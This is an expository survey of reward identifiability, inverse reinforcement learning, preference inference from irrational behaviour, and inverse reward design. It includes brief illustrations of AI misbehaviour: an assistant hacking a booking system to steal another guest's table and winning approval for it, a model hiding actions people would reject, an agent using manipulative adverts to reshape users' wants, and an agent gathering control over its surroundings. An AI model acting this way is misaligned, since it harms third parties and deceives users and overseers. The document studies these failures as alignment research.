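Someone with the second reward function who starts in the kitchen gets a discounted total of 2 whatever they do. Staying forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and leaving immediately and never returning earns 2 + 0 = 2. If they start in the study, the total is always 0. Since their choices don't affect the total, they choose at random, just as an indifferent person does.

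Suppose the door jams, so that trying to leave keeps the person in the same room. The indifferent person still chooses at random. The kitchen lover gets 2 for trying to leave the kitchen and 1 for staying, with the same future either way, so they try the door about 73% of the time. When the door is jammed, a person's choices in each room show the difference between their rewards for leaving and staying there. In the home with the working door, the formula makes this difference in the kitchen equal to half of V(kitchen) − V(study). The two environments together therefore determine V(kitchen) − V(study), which leaves the rewards known except for a constant added to all of them.

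A second discount factor has the same effect. If the kitchen lover cared only about the current hour (γ = 0), they would compare 2 with 1 and again choose to leave the kitchen 73% of the time, even with a working door. A deadline can also help, because in the last hour there is no future to consider. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour leading up to a deadline can identify the reward function, up to a constant, in a single environment. Their proof requires that the reward doesn't change over time, that the final reward is known, and that the person's actions have sufficiently varied effects.

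Assumptions about the reward function can also replace a second environment. If the reward depends only on the room, staying and leaving must earn the same, which rules out the kitchen lover. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward function is sparse or has low rank, meaning it has a simple structure with few independent parts. Economists met the same problem when modelling how people make sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the normalisations that they and machine learning researchers use to settle on one answer. A normalisation that is only a convention makes the answer unique but gives no reason to think it is true, so the result may mislead an agent in a new environment.

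Describing the world in more detail doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces. When the starting distribution and transition probabilities are fixed, behaviour can't rule out the same kind of shift by a function of the state, or any change to the reward in situations that have zero probability.

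### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues state their condition for two environments in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the transition tables for action a in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ the discount factors. For each action, put the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, and then stack the results for all actions. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

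rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts how many columns are independent. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown value in each environment, and the missing 1 reflects the constant that nobody can determine. For the working and jammed doors the rank is 3, as required. For two copies of the home with the working door it is only 2.

The environments need not differ much. Rolland and colleagues used a grid of 100 squares in which a random move replaced the chosen one 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward function up to a constant. The condition also held when they kept the rate of random moves the same and changed only the discount factor.

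Meeting the condition may not be enough, however, when data is limited. If the door sticks only 1% of the time, the rank is still 3, but the kitchen lover now tries to leave the kitchen about 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the indifferent person. Telling them apart would take several hundred thousand observed choices. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle that measures how differently actions work in the two environments. The larger the angle, the better the learned reward function transfers to a new environment.

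Some ambiguity remains however many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is never identifiable if the state includes something that evolves entirely on its own, such as the weather. A person's behaviour can show what they prefer to do on sunny days, but not how much they like sunny days, because nothing they do affects the weather.

### When a partly identified reward is good enough

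If neither a person nor an agent can change the weather, the agent doesn't need to know how much the person likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues make this precise for an agent that has learned some reward function that fits a person's behaviour in two environments and now has to act in a third. The agent is sure to act optimally there exactly when observing the person in the third environment would not narrow down the reward function any further. Otherwise, the observation could rule out a candidate reward function that calls for different behaviour in the third environment, and the agent might have learned that one.

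This test also compares ranks. It uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer can run it before deployment without knowing the true reward.

In one experiment, wind pushed an agent around a grid, and the wind's direction was part of the state. No number of demonstrators was enough to identify the reward function. But after observing demonstrators under four different wind distributions, Rolland and colleagues could train an agent that acted optimally under new ones. They also tested a standard model of how a firm invests, with 400 states. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the learned reward still gave the right behaviour when random shocks to productivity were much larger. When they also assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), they could identify it exactly.

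Rolland and colleagues' test assumes perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider finite data in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They split an agent's possible regret in a new environment into two parts. One part shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias that more demonstrations in the same environments cannot reduce. This bias is large if the best behaviour in the new environment depends heavily on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveals. An agent that gained the ability to seed clouds would face it, because the right action would then depend on how much people like sunshine.

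### Choosing environments in practice

Since demonstrations usually cost more than changes to a simulator or a test track, it can pay to choose environments carefully. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose them by regret. Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions, favouring those that fit the demonstrations so far.
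2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average regret across the sample.
3. Choose the environment in which even this policy has the highest average regret.
4. Observe the demonstrator there and update the probabilities of the reward functions.

Amin and Singh's greedy method is designed to eliminate as many reward functions as possible, whereas this algorithm is designed to resolve only the uncertainty that would lead to bad decisions. It therefore uses no demonstrations to distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour in every available environment.

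Kleine Buening and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns rewards from demonstrations in a maze and can add or move the maze's obstacles. The maze had three goals, worth 1 each, and patches of lava, worth −1. The algorithm was given two demonstrations in each version of the maze, and after three versions it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze was fixed, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the other two remained unknown. Randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and sometimes blocked the demonstrator's way completely.

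Sampling reward functions in this way is too slow for larger problems, so for those Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate one reward function from each environment separately and another from all of them together. They then choose the environment where the joint estimate does worst, as judged by the separate estimates, as the next one. They tested this version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, with 50 demonstrations for each method. The table gives average scores in new environments, on a scale where 100 matches the demonstrator and 0 matches random actions.

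| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learned from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one on every task. The evidence that choosing the environments carefully helps is weaker. Random environments did slightly better than carefully chosen ones on two of the four tasks, and the standard errors are too large for any of the differences between them to be clear. On the Swimmer task, copying the demonstrator beat every method that learned a reward function, apparently because the same movements worked well in all the altered environments.

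Villin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, explain that careful choice should matter when many of the available environments are redundant. Their algorithm first goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then picks the environment that is expected to reveal the most about aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. After the first phase, their guarantee no longer depends on the number of environments, so redundant ones do little harm. A method that continued to take turns would keep wasting demonstrations on them.

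Their experiments fit this account. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and measured its worst regret over 1,000 new ones. When the ten were about equally distinctive, taking turns gave a regret of 0.032 and the new algorithm 0.029, while using a single environment gave 0.182. When some were much more distinctive than others, taking turns gave 0.196, the 2024 regret method 0.165 and the new algorithm 0.136. Skipping the new algorithm's first phase lowered its regret further, to 0.126. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, this shortened version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100.

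These demonstrators were simulated and followed exactly the noisy model that the algorithm assumes, with a known λ. This matters because the algorithm, surprisingly, often picked mazes with no way to reach any goal. Such mazes are informative under this model, although Kleine Buening and colleagues regard them as useless and their regret criterion avoids them. A noisy demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. A real person might instead give up or keep trying a blocked route, and an algorithm that took this behaviour as evidence about rewards would draw the wrong conclusion.

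Other methods, such as the one in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keep the environment fixed and choose which demonstrations to ask for. They can learn more from each demonstration, but they can't remove ambiguity that would remain even if the person's whole policy were known.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: corrections, emergency stops, and choices between two courses of action. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one shows that the chosen actions beat many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, choices narrowed it down most, because they can involve different starting points and courses of action that a sensible person would never take. For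 example, asking someone whether they would rather start in the kitchen or the study could tell the kitchen lover from the indifferent person without touching the door.

Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward function. In their method, a teacher who knows the true reward therefore first picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks feedback within them that is informative and takes little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, this led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

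### Acting well without learning the reward first

An agent can sometimes do what people want even when nobody could learn the reward function, as in the weather example. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives a sharper version of this in a setting modelled on chatbots. A language model writes a batch of responses to a prompt, each either good or bad, and a selector has to pick a good one. The selector has training data showing which responses to earlier prompts were good. Each new response has at least some minimum probability of being good, so a large enough batch almost certainly contains a good one.

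The obvious method is to learn a reward function from the training data and pick the response it rates highest, but Hanneke and colleagues give a simple case where this can fail. Each prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second is good for some prompts and bad for others, with no pattern. The training data cannot show whether the second response is good for a new prompt, so a reward function that fits the data perfectly may rate it as good when it is bad, and the selector may then pick it. The selector could succeed without any training data by picking the first response whenever it is in the batch and the second otherwise, since the second must be good if the batch contains nothing else.

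A more careful choice among the reward functions that fit the data would solve that case, but every method that first learns to label responses as good or bad fails on the next example. The possible responses are numbered, and those up to some cut-off are good. The cut-off varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, and the language model writes only the last good response and the first bad one, with equal probability. A reward function learned in advance can't be used to find the cut-off for a new prompt. If there are many possible responses, it will usually either give these two the same label or swap their labels about as often as it gets them right, so the selector does little better than chance. But always picking the lower-numbered response in the batch works every time.

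This failure depends on the learned reward having only two levels. A reward function that gave lower-numbered responses higher scores would solve the example. Hanneke and colleagues do not settle whether learning such graded rewards first would always be enough. Reward models for chatbots usually give graded scores, so the result does not prove that the usual method fails.

Their own method compares responses instead of rating them. It learns from the training data to pick out the good response from a pair with one good and one bad. For a new prompt, it compares every pair in the batch and picks the response with the most wins. If it judges every pair of one good and one bad response correctly, every good response beats every bad one, so the winner must be good.

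Hanneke and colleagues prove that the task is learnable exactly when its "alignment dimension" is finite. This is the length of the longest list of cases, each a prompt with two responses, for which every possible pattern of winners matches some reward function under consideration. It is 0 in both examples, because the first or lower-numbered response is never bad when the other is good. When the alignment dimension d is at least 1, the amount of training data needed grows roughly as k²d/ε, where k is the number of responses in a batch and ε is the error rate.

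They also examine a pessimistic selector, which discards any reward function under which every response in the batch is bad, then rates each response by the lowest reward that any remaining function gives it. This selector solves the example with the numbered responses, but it fails on a slightly changed version of the first example, in which the two responses swap roles for a single unknown prompt. For any new prompt, either response could be the bad one, so the pessimistic selector rates both as bad and has no basis for choosing. A different selector could pick the first response unless the training data show that the prompt is the exception. It would rarely go wrong, because a prompt common enough to matter will probably have appeared in the training data.

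## Assumptions about the people whose values are inferred

Methods that infer a reward function from behaviour usually assume that people choose optimally or nearly so. But people put things off, misjudge odds and give in to cravings, and an algorithm that ignores this treats their mistakes as evidence of what they value. To avoid this, an algorithm could learn how people go wrong as well as what they want, but it would need more than their behaviour to tell the two apart.

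### Five readings of one habit

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). They generously assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so knows what the person would do in every situation.

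Suppose Nina buys cigarettes every Monday, smokes all week, and throws away the rest of the packet every Sunday. At least five combinations of R and p fit this behavior.

| Reading | What Nina wants | How she chooses | What an assistant would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | To stop smoking, although she enjoys it | Sensibly, except when she has a craving | Help her stop |
| Fully rational | This exact routine: 1 for each action in it, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep the routine going |
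| Fully anti-rational | Anything else: −1 for each action in the routine, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Break the routine in any way |
| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 for every action | Follows the routine whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| Reversed | The opposite of the ordinary reading | Flips the sign of what she wants, then chooses as in the ordinary reading | Keep her smoking |

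All five readings predict the same behaviour. Changing the environment can settle many ambiguities when people choose well, but it doesn't help here, because the readings also make the same predictions about Nina in any new environment. Any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with the indifferent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

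*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No data can change the theories' relative probability, but a physicist can use either one. An assistant can't treat the five readings as interchangeable, because they call for different actions.

When several theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this preference does not help either:

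1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little code. No reading can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into the fully rational, fully anti-rational or indifferent reading, so these three are about as simple as a reading can be.
3. The ordinary reading needs extra information about how far each choice departs from what Nina wants. Such details are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and the same person may judge differently when questions come in a different order.

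The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express basic operations, such as finding a maximum, in a short program. The third is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, the reversed reading is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't settle whether Nina wants to stop smoking or carry on.

### What a few assumptions can do

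People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them, plus enough data, will be sufficient to infer people's values.

Nina's case gives some idea of how many assumptions are needed. If we assume that what people want affects their choices, and usually in ways that help them get it, we can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent readings, and probably the reversed one. But this assumption favours the fully rational reading, in which Nina never makes a mistake. To rule out that reading, we could assume that people care about a few broad outcomes, such as health and pleasure, rather than each action in a routine. That still leaves a rational Nina who enjoys smoking during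 the week and likes a fresh start on Sundays. To rule her out, we would have to assume something like that throwing cigarettes away is better evidence of what Nina wants than lighting one. Many people would accept this, but favouring her plans over her impulses is partly a moral judgement.

Evidence about how a person decides could replace some of these assumptions. In a poker example from the paper, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and guess from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Someone who could read the decision procedure in Alice's head could tell which one she has, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure stood for, and working that out for a human brain is another hard problem.

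The reply that appeals to normative assumptions therefore seems right, since the theorem shows only that data are not enough without such assumptions. The reply leaves open how accurate the assumptions have to be, which is what matters in practice.

### Which errors an algorithm tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies an algorithm that assumes people choose one way when they actually choose another. With unlimited data, the algorithm learns a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were true. The most important case is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's value if the person chooses optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently the person picks better actions.

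Unlike other errors, an error in β is harmless, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which never changes which of two policies is better. For example, if someone picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the inferred reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee if we assume β is 1, and 0.5 higher if we assume β is 2.

| Error in an algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model | Finds the best policy? | Ranks all policies correctly? |
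| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong β | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong pattern of mistakes, but the best action is always the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Wrong transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The second row allows for many kinds of mistakes but not Nina's, at least on the ordinary reading, because smoking is her most likely action whenever she has a craving. An algorithm that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour allows for no mistakes.

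To see how the discount factor can cause trouble, suppose someone can either take a treat worth 1 or sign a form. Under reward function A, signing has no consequences. Under reward function B, the form is for a loan, which brings a reward of 182 at once and a reward of −200 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the loan is worth 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, so A and B lead to the same choices. With a discount factor of 0.90, it is worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2, which is more than the treat, so the person would sign under B but not under A.

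Now suppose the person's reward function is A and their discount factor is 0.90, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. It cannot rule out B. If it selects B and an agent then optimises B with the person's real discount factor, the agent will sign them up for the loan.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can leave the learned reward function about 0.5 from the true one. With transition probabilities, for example, an algorithm that assumes a coin is fair can't rule out a huge reward for heads and an equally huge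 penalty for tails, because the two cancel out on average, but they no longer do if the coin is slightly biased.

Some error of this kind is almost certain. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically. Such people are more impatient about short delays than about long ones, so no single discount factor describes them.

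But these theorems concern the worst case, where one badly chosen pair of reward functions can break the guarantee. An algorithm that preferred small rewards would choose A over B. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the algorithm to likely reward functions might avoid some of the failures, provided the true reward function is among the likely ones. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the learned reward and more accurate models led to smaller errors. More accurate models therefore seem worth having, even though they cannot provide a guarantee.

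### When people approve of the wrong thing

Similar problems arise when people rate what an AI system does. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. People may also prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, and someone with an addiction may reward the assistant for feeding it.

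Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Language models now know such things, but developers still train them on human feedback because they lack a reliable way to turn a model's knowledge of what people want into its objective. When Dragan gave the talk, asking the model was not reliable enough. One model gave opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether it had to explain its answer. A capable model that pursues a goal it knows people would reject also has a reason to hide its actions.

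An agent can protect itself against some errors by staying uncertain about the reward function. For instance, if it has only seen that a little persuasion is good, it should not conclude that a lot is better. But Dragan points out that uncertainty does not help when feedback is systematically wrong. Suppose the booking assistant initially gives equal probability to the user wanting an honest booking and the user wanting any booking at all. It assigns a 10% chance that a user who wants an honest booking will approve of a stolen table, and a 90% chance that a user who wants any booking will. If a user who never learns where the tables came from approves five times in a row, the odds become 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong objective. By then, even a pessimistic agent would probably have dropped the right objective from its set of candidates.

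An uncertain agent may also gain by changing what people want, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. Suppose an agent can either serve someone's present wants, for a return of 10, or use manipulative adverts to make them want something that is easy to supply. If only the original wants count, which the agent considers 95% likely, the adverts lead to a return of 9. If the new wants count instead, the return is 100. The expected return from the adverts is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 100 = 13.55, which is more than 10, so the agent uses them.

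### What there is to infer

These arguments treat the true reward function as a fact about a person that an algorithm can get right or wrong. Researchers disagree about what kind of fact it is and whether it exists before somebody constructs it.

Armstrong has since proposed constructing a single utility function from a person's "partial preferences", the limited comparisons people make in their own mental models, such as Nina's thought that a cigarette would be nice now. An algorithm would group these preferences, extend them to new situations and combine them. Preferences about preferences, such as Nina's wish that she didn't want to smoke, would change the weights of the others. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they think it would make them happy and respected, the algorithm would record a preference for happiness and respect, and would steer them away from that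 person if they were mistaken.

On this view, people have no hidden true preferences for the result to match. The proposal therefore aims for a utility function that is good enough, and it assumes that different reasonable ways of combining preferences would all avoid terrible outcomes. It also needs a way to find partial preferences in a human brain, which is the same difficulty as in the poker example.

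Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, looks for values in emotion. He objects that a utility function records which option a person chooses but not why. In one psychological test, children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two, even though they understand the rule, so a naive observer would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

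Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. The person comes to value these concepts for their own sake, and the brain stores their value at least partly as positive or negative feeling. This would explain why feelings spread as a learning algorithm's value estimates do. Someone who is afraid of snakes may come to dread the zoo, and then any conversation that could lead to an invitation to the zoo. But the brain processes wanting and liking separately, so feeling cannot fully explain what people value. Sotala conjectures that what people like should take priority, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. On this view, whether smoking is among Nina's values would depend largely on whether she still enjoys it.

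de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a single utility function leaves out which things people value for the sake of others. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. In the paper's formula, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose flu is worth −100, the vaccine lowers its probability from 10% to 4%, and a sore arm is worth −1. The vaccine is then worth −1 + 0.06 × 100 = 5. If Miriam became immune, it would be worth −1.

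An observer who knows this structure can infer values that a person has never shown in behaviour. For example, we can infer from people's concern for their health that almost anyone would object to a scorpion in the bedroom. The same reasoning applies to disasters that have never happened, where there is no behaviour to learn from.

An ordinary reward function can represent Miriam's case if it assigns rewards to the flu and the sore arm and leaves the vaccine's benefit to the value function. The distinction between reward and value is lost when an algorithm treats the 5 as a reward for being vaccinated. The same confusion keeps the agent of Marklund and colleagues stuck at the means. The argument is therefore stronger against methods that ignore what people expect to happen than against reward functions in general. De Font-Reaulx accepts that model-based reinforcement learning has the basic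 tools. But an algorithm that uses them needs information about what people believe, and it still needs a rule for what to do for a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless.

These accounts can lead an assistant to behave differently. Suppose someone took up running for their health and has come to love it, and the assistant finds a pill with the same health benefits. The pill is a good substitute if running is still only a means to health. But if Sotala is right that people come to value such things for their own sake, offering the pill as a replacement would be a mistake, and the assistant could not tell this from the history of the preference.

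*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether maximisation is the right model. It cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A reward function can express a simple version of this by giving 0 when every variable is within its limits and −1 otherwise. But even when every variable was within its limits, an agent that maximises this reward over time would still have a reason to build up reserves or gain more control over its surroundings, because doing so would lower the chance of a −1 later.

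### Values without a common scale

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, raises a more basic objection, which draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. If Berlin is right, some pairs have no correct ranking, so there is no true reward function to find, however much we learn about people. Assistance games, in which a machine tries to learn a reward function that only the person knows, would not solve this, because the machine can be uncertain about which reward function the person has but not about whether one exists.

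An agent does not need a complete ranking of the options. For example, an assistant helping a family arrange care for an elderly father could score each plan separately for independence and safety.

| Plan | Independence | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 9 | 3 |
| Alarm button | 6 | 7 |
| Cameras in every room | 2 | 6 |

The alarm button is better than the cameras for both safety and independence, so the assistant can reject the cameras without deciding how much independence to give up for a given gain in safety.

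Spizzirri responds that this only postpones the problem, because the assistant must eventually choose between the other two plans. Spizzirri argues that weighing independence against safety would bring back the common scale, choosing arbitrarily would give up the claim to be aligned with human values, and asking the family about every decision would be impractical.

The objection to choosing arbitrarily seems weak. If neither plan is better and they are not equally good either, there is no correct answer for the assistant to miss. People choose between careers in this situation without betraying their values. A series of arbitrary choices can still do harm. The assistant might switch from no monitoring to the alarm button, and later from the alarm button to a plan that scores 8 for independence and 3 for safety. Neither switch is a clear mistake, but the father ends up with a plan worse than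 no monitoring. The assistant can avoid this by remembering the plans it has given up and never choosing one worse than any of them.

This reply assumes that the list of values stays fixed and that the values keep their meaning, which Spizzirri also disputes. Suppose developers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval, which they count as consent, before it takes any important action. Over time the user grows attached to the assistant and approves things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets a perfect score for consent, even though the user's approval no longer protects them as the developers intended. Retraining on newer data may not fix this if the data still count every approval as consent. Spizzirri prefers a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can build one.

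## Treating the designer's reward function as evidence

Designers usually arrive at a reward function by trial and error. When eight research teams described their methods for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all had adjusted the reward function by hand until the simulated car drove acceptably. This process checks the reward function only in the situations the designer tried, but an agent that takes the function literally will also apply it in situations the designer never considered.

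*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent treat the designer's reward function as evidence about the true reward function. The agent infers the true reward from this proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for, rather than from behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

### From the proxy back to the true reward

In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where it can. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass, so the proxy contains no sensible value for lava. A robot that follows the proxy literally may later drive straight through lava. Inverse reward design tries to prevent this in three steps:

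1. The agent assumes that the designer picked a proxy that leads to good, or nearly good, behaviour in the training environment.
2. For each candidate true reward function, it works out how likely the designer would have been to pick this proxy if that candidate were correct.
3. In a new environment, it plans cautiously wherever the plausible candidates disagree.

The reward for a course of action is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be a candidate's weights, w̃ the proxy's weights, and φ̃ the average feature totals when the robot follows the proxy in the training environment. The likelihood is

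P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that the designer could have chosen. Multiplying the likelihood by the candidate's prior probability, and rescaling, gives its probability after seeing the proxy.

Suppose the training map has a six-step dirt path and a four-step shortcut across grass. Each step has a reward of −1. Under one candidate reward function, grass is harmless, and under the other, each step on grass has an additional reward of −2. The designer can choose between two proxies, one for each path, and picks the one for the dirt path. That path has a total reward of −6 under both candidates, so the numerator is the same. Z(w) differs because the shortcut's total is −4 if grass is harmless and −12 if it is not. With β = 1, the designer would pick the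 dirt path with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%, if grass is harmless, and 99.8% if it is not. The designer's choice is therefore about 8 times as likely under the candidate that penalises grass.

Neither path contains lava, so a penalty for lava changes neither the numerator nor Z(w). The agent learns something about grass from the proxy, but a candidate that penalises lava remains exactly as probable, relative to one that ignores it, as it was before.

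In realistic problems Z(w) is hard to compute. It sums over the infinitely many proxies the designer could have chosen, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the agent would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and adds up only their terms. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible courses of action, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The agent works out how it would behave under the designer's chosen proxy in the training environment, then proceeds as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

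### Planning with the remaining uncertainty

An agent that maximised its average reward might still take a shortcut through lava if it thought a penalty was unlikely, just as the cleaning robot would cross the rug at a 40% risk of breaking the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent sample reward functions from its beliefs and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If any sampled function has a large enough penalty for lava, the agent avoids the lava.

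This planner needs a common zero point for the candidates, as the following rewards for two routes show.

| Candidate | Route A | Route B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Second, with 10 added | 12 | 14 |

Adding 10 to both routes' scores under the second candidate does not change which route scores higher there. But the cautious planner switches from B to A, because A's worst case rises from 2 to 5 while B's stays at 3. One solution is to give the starting state a value of zero under every candidate, which makes the robot stay put when it knows very little. In preliminary tests, giving the average behaviour from training a value of zero worked better, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

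Taking the worst reward function separately at each step also worked better than taking one worst case for the whole route. The whole-route method needs a single sampled function that penalises every dangerous type of terrain, and a small sample may not contain such a function.

### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using the method entered lava with how often a robot that optimised the proxy directly did.

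In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions, and the robot preferred targets where the two readings matched.

The harder versions had no indicator for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. When the designer used 1,000 examples of familiar terrain to fit a function predicting these values directly from the numbers, the method worked about as well as with indicators. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so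 it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

The cautious planner avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. It also needs its candidate reward functions to include one close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close.

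### Asking about options the designer rejected

More information from the designer could make the agent less cautious. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopper whose assistant buys flights. She penalises price and layovers, and the assistant picks the right flight in training. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one in training, and it later buys one. Inverse reward design can detect that her preference about overnight flights is unknown, but it cannot infer that preference.

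The method asks the designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time. In one question, the first function would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her ideal flight, but choosing the second shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The agent picks the questions it expects to reveal the most about what she wants. In tests with simulated people, after about five answers, even randomly chosen questions with only a few options led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design.

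### One reward function for each environment

A designer who tunes one reward function for several environments often fixes one and breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate function for each environment. The agent computes the likelihood of each function in the environment it was written for, multiplies the likelihoods together, and plans with the average of the resulting reward functions.

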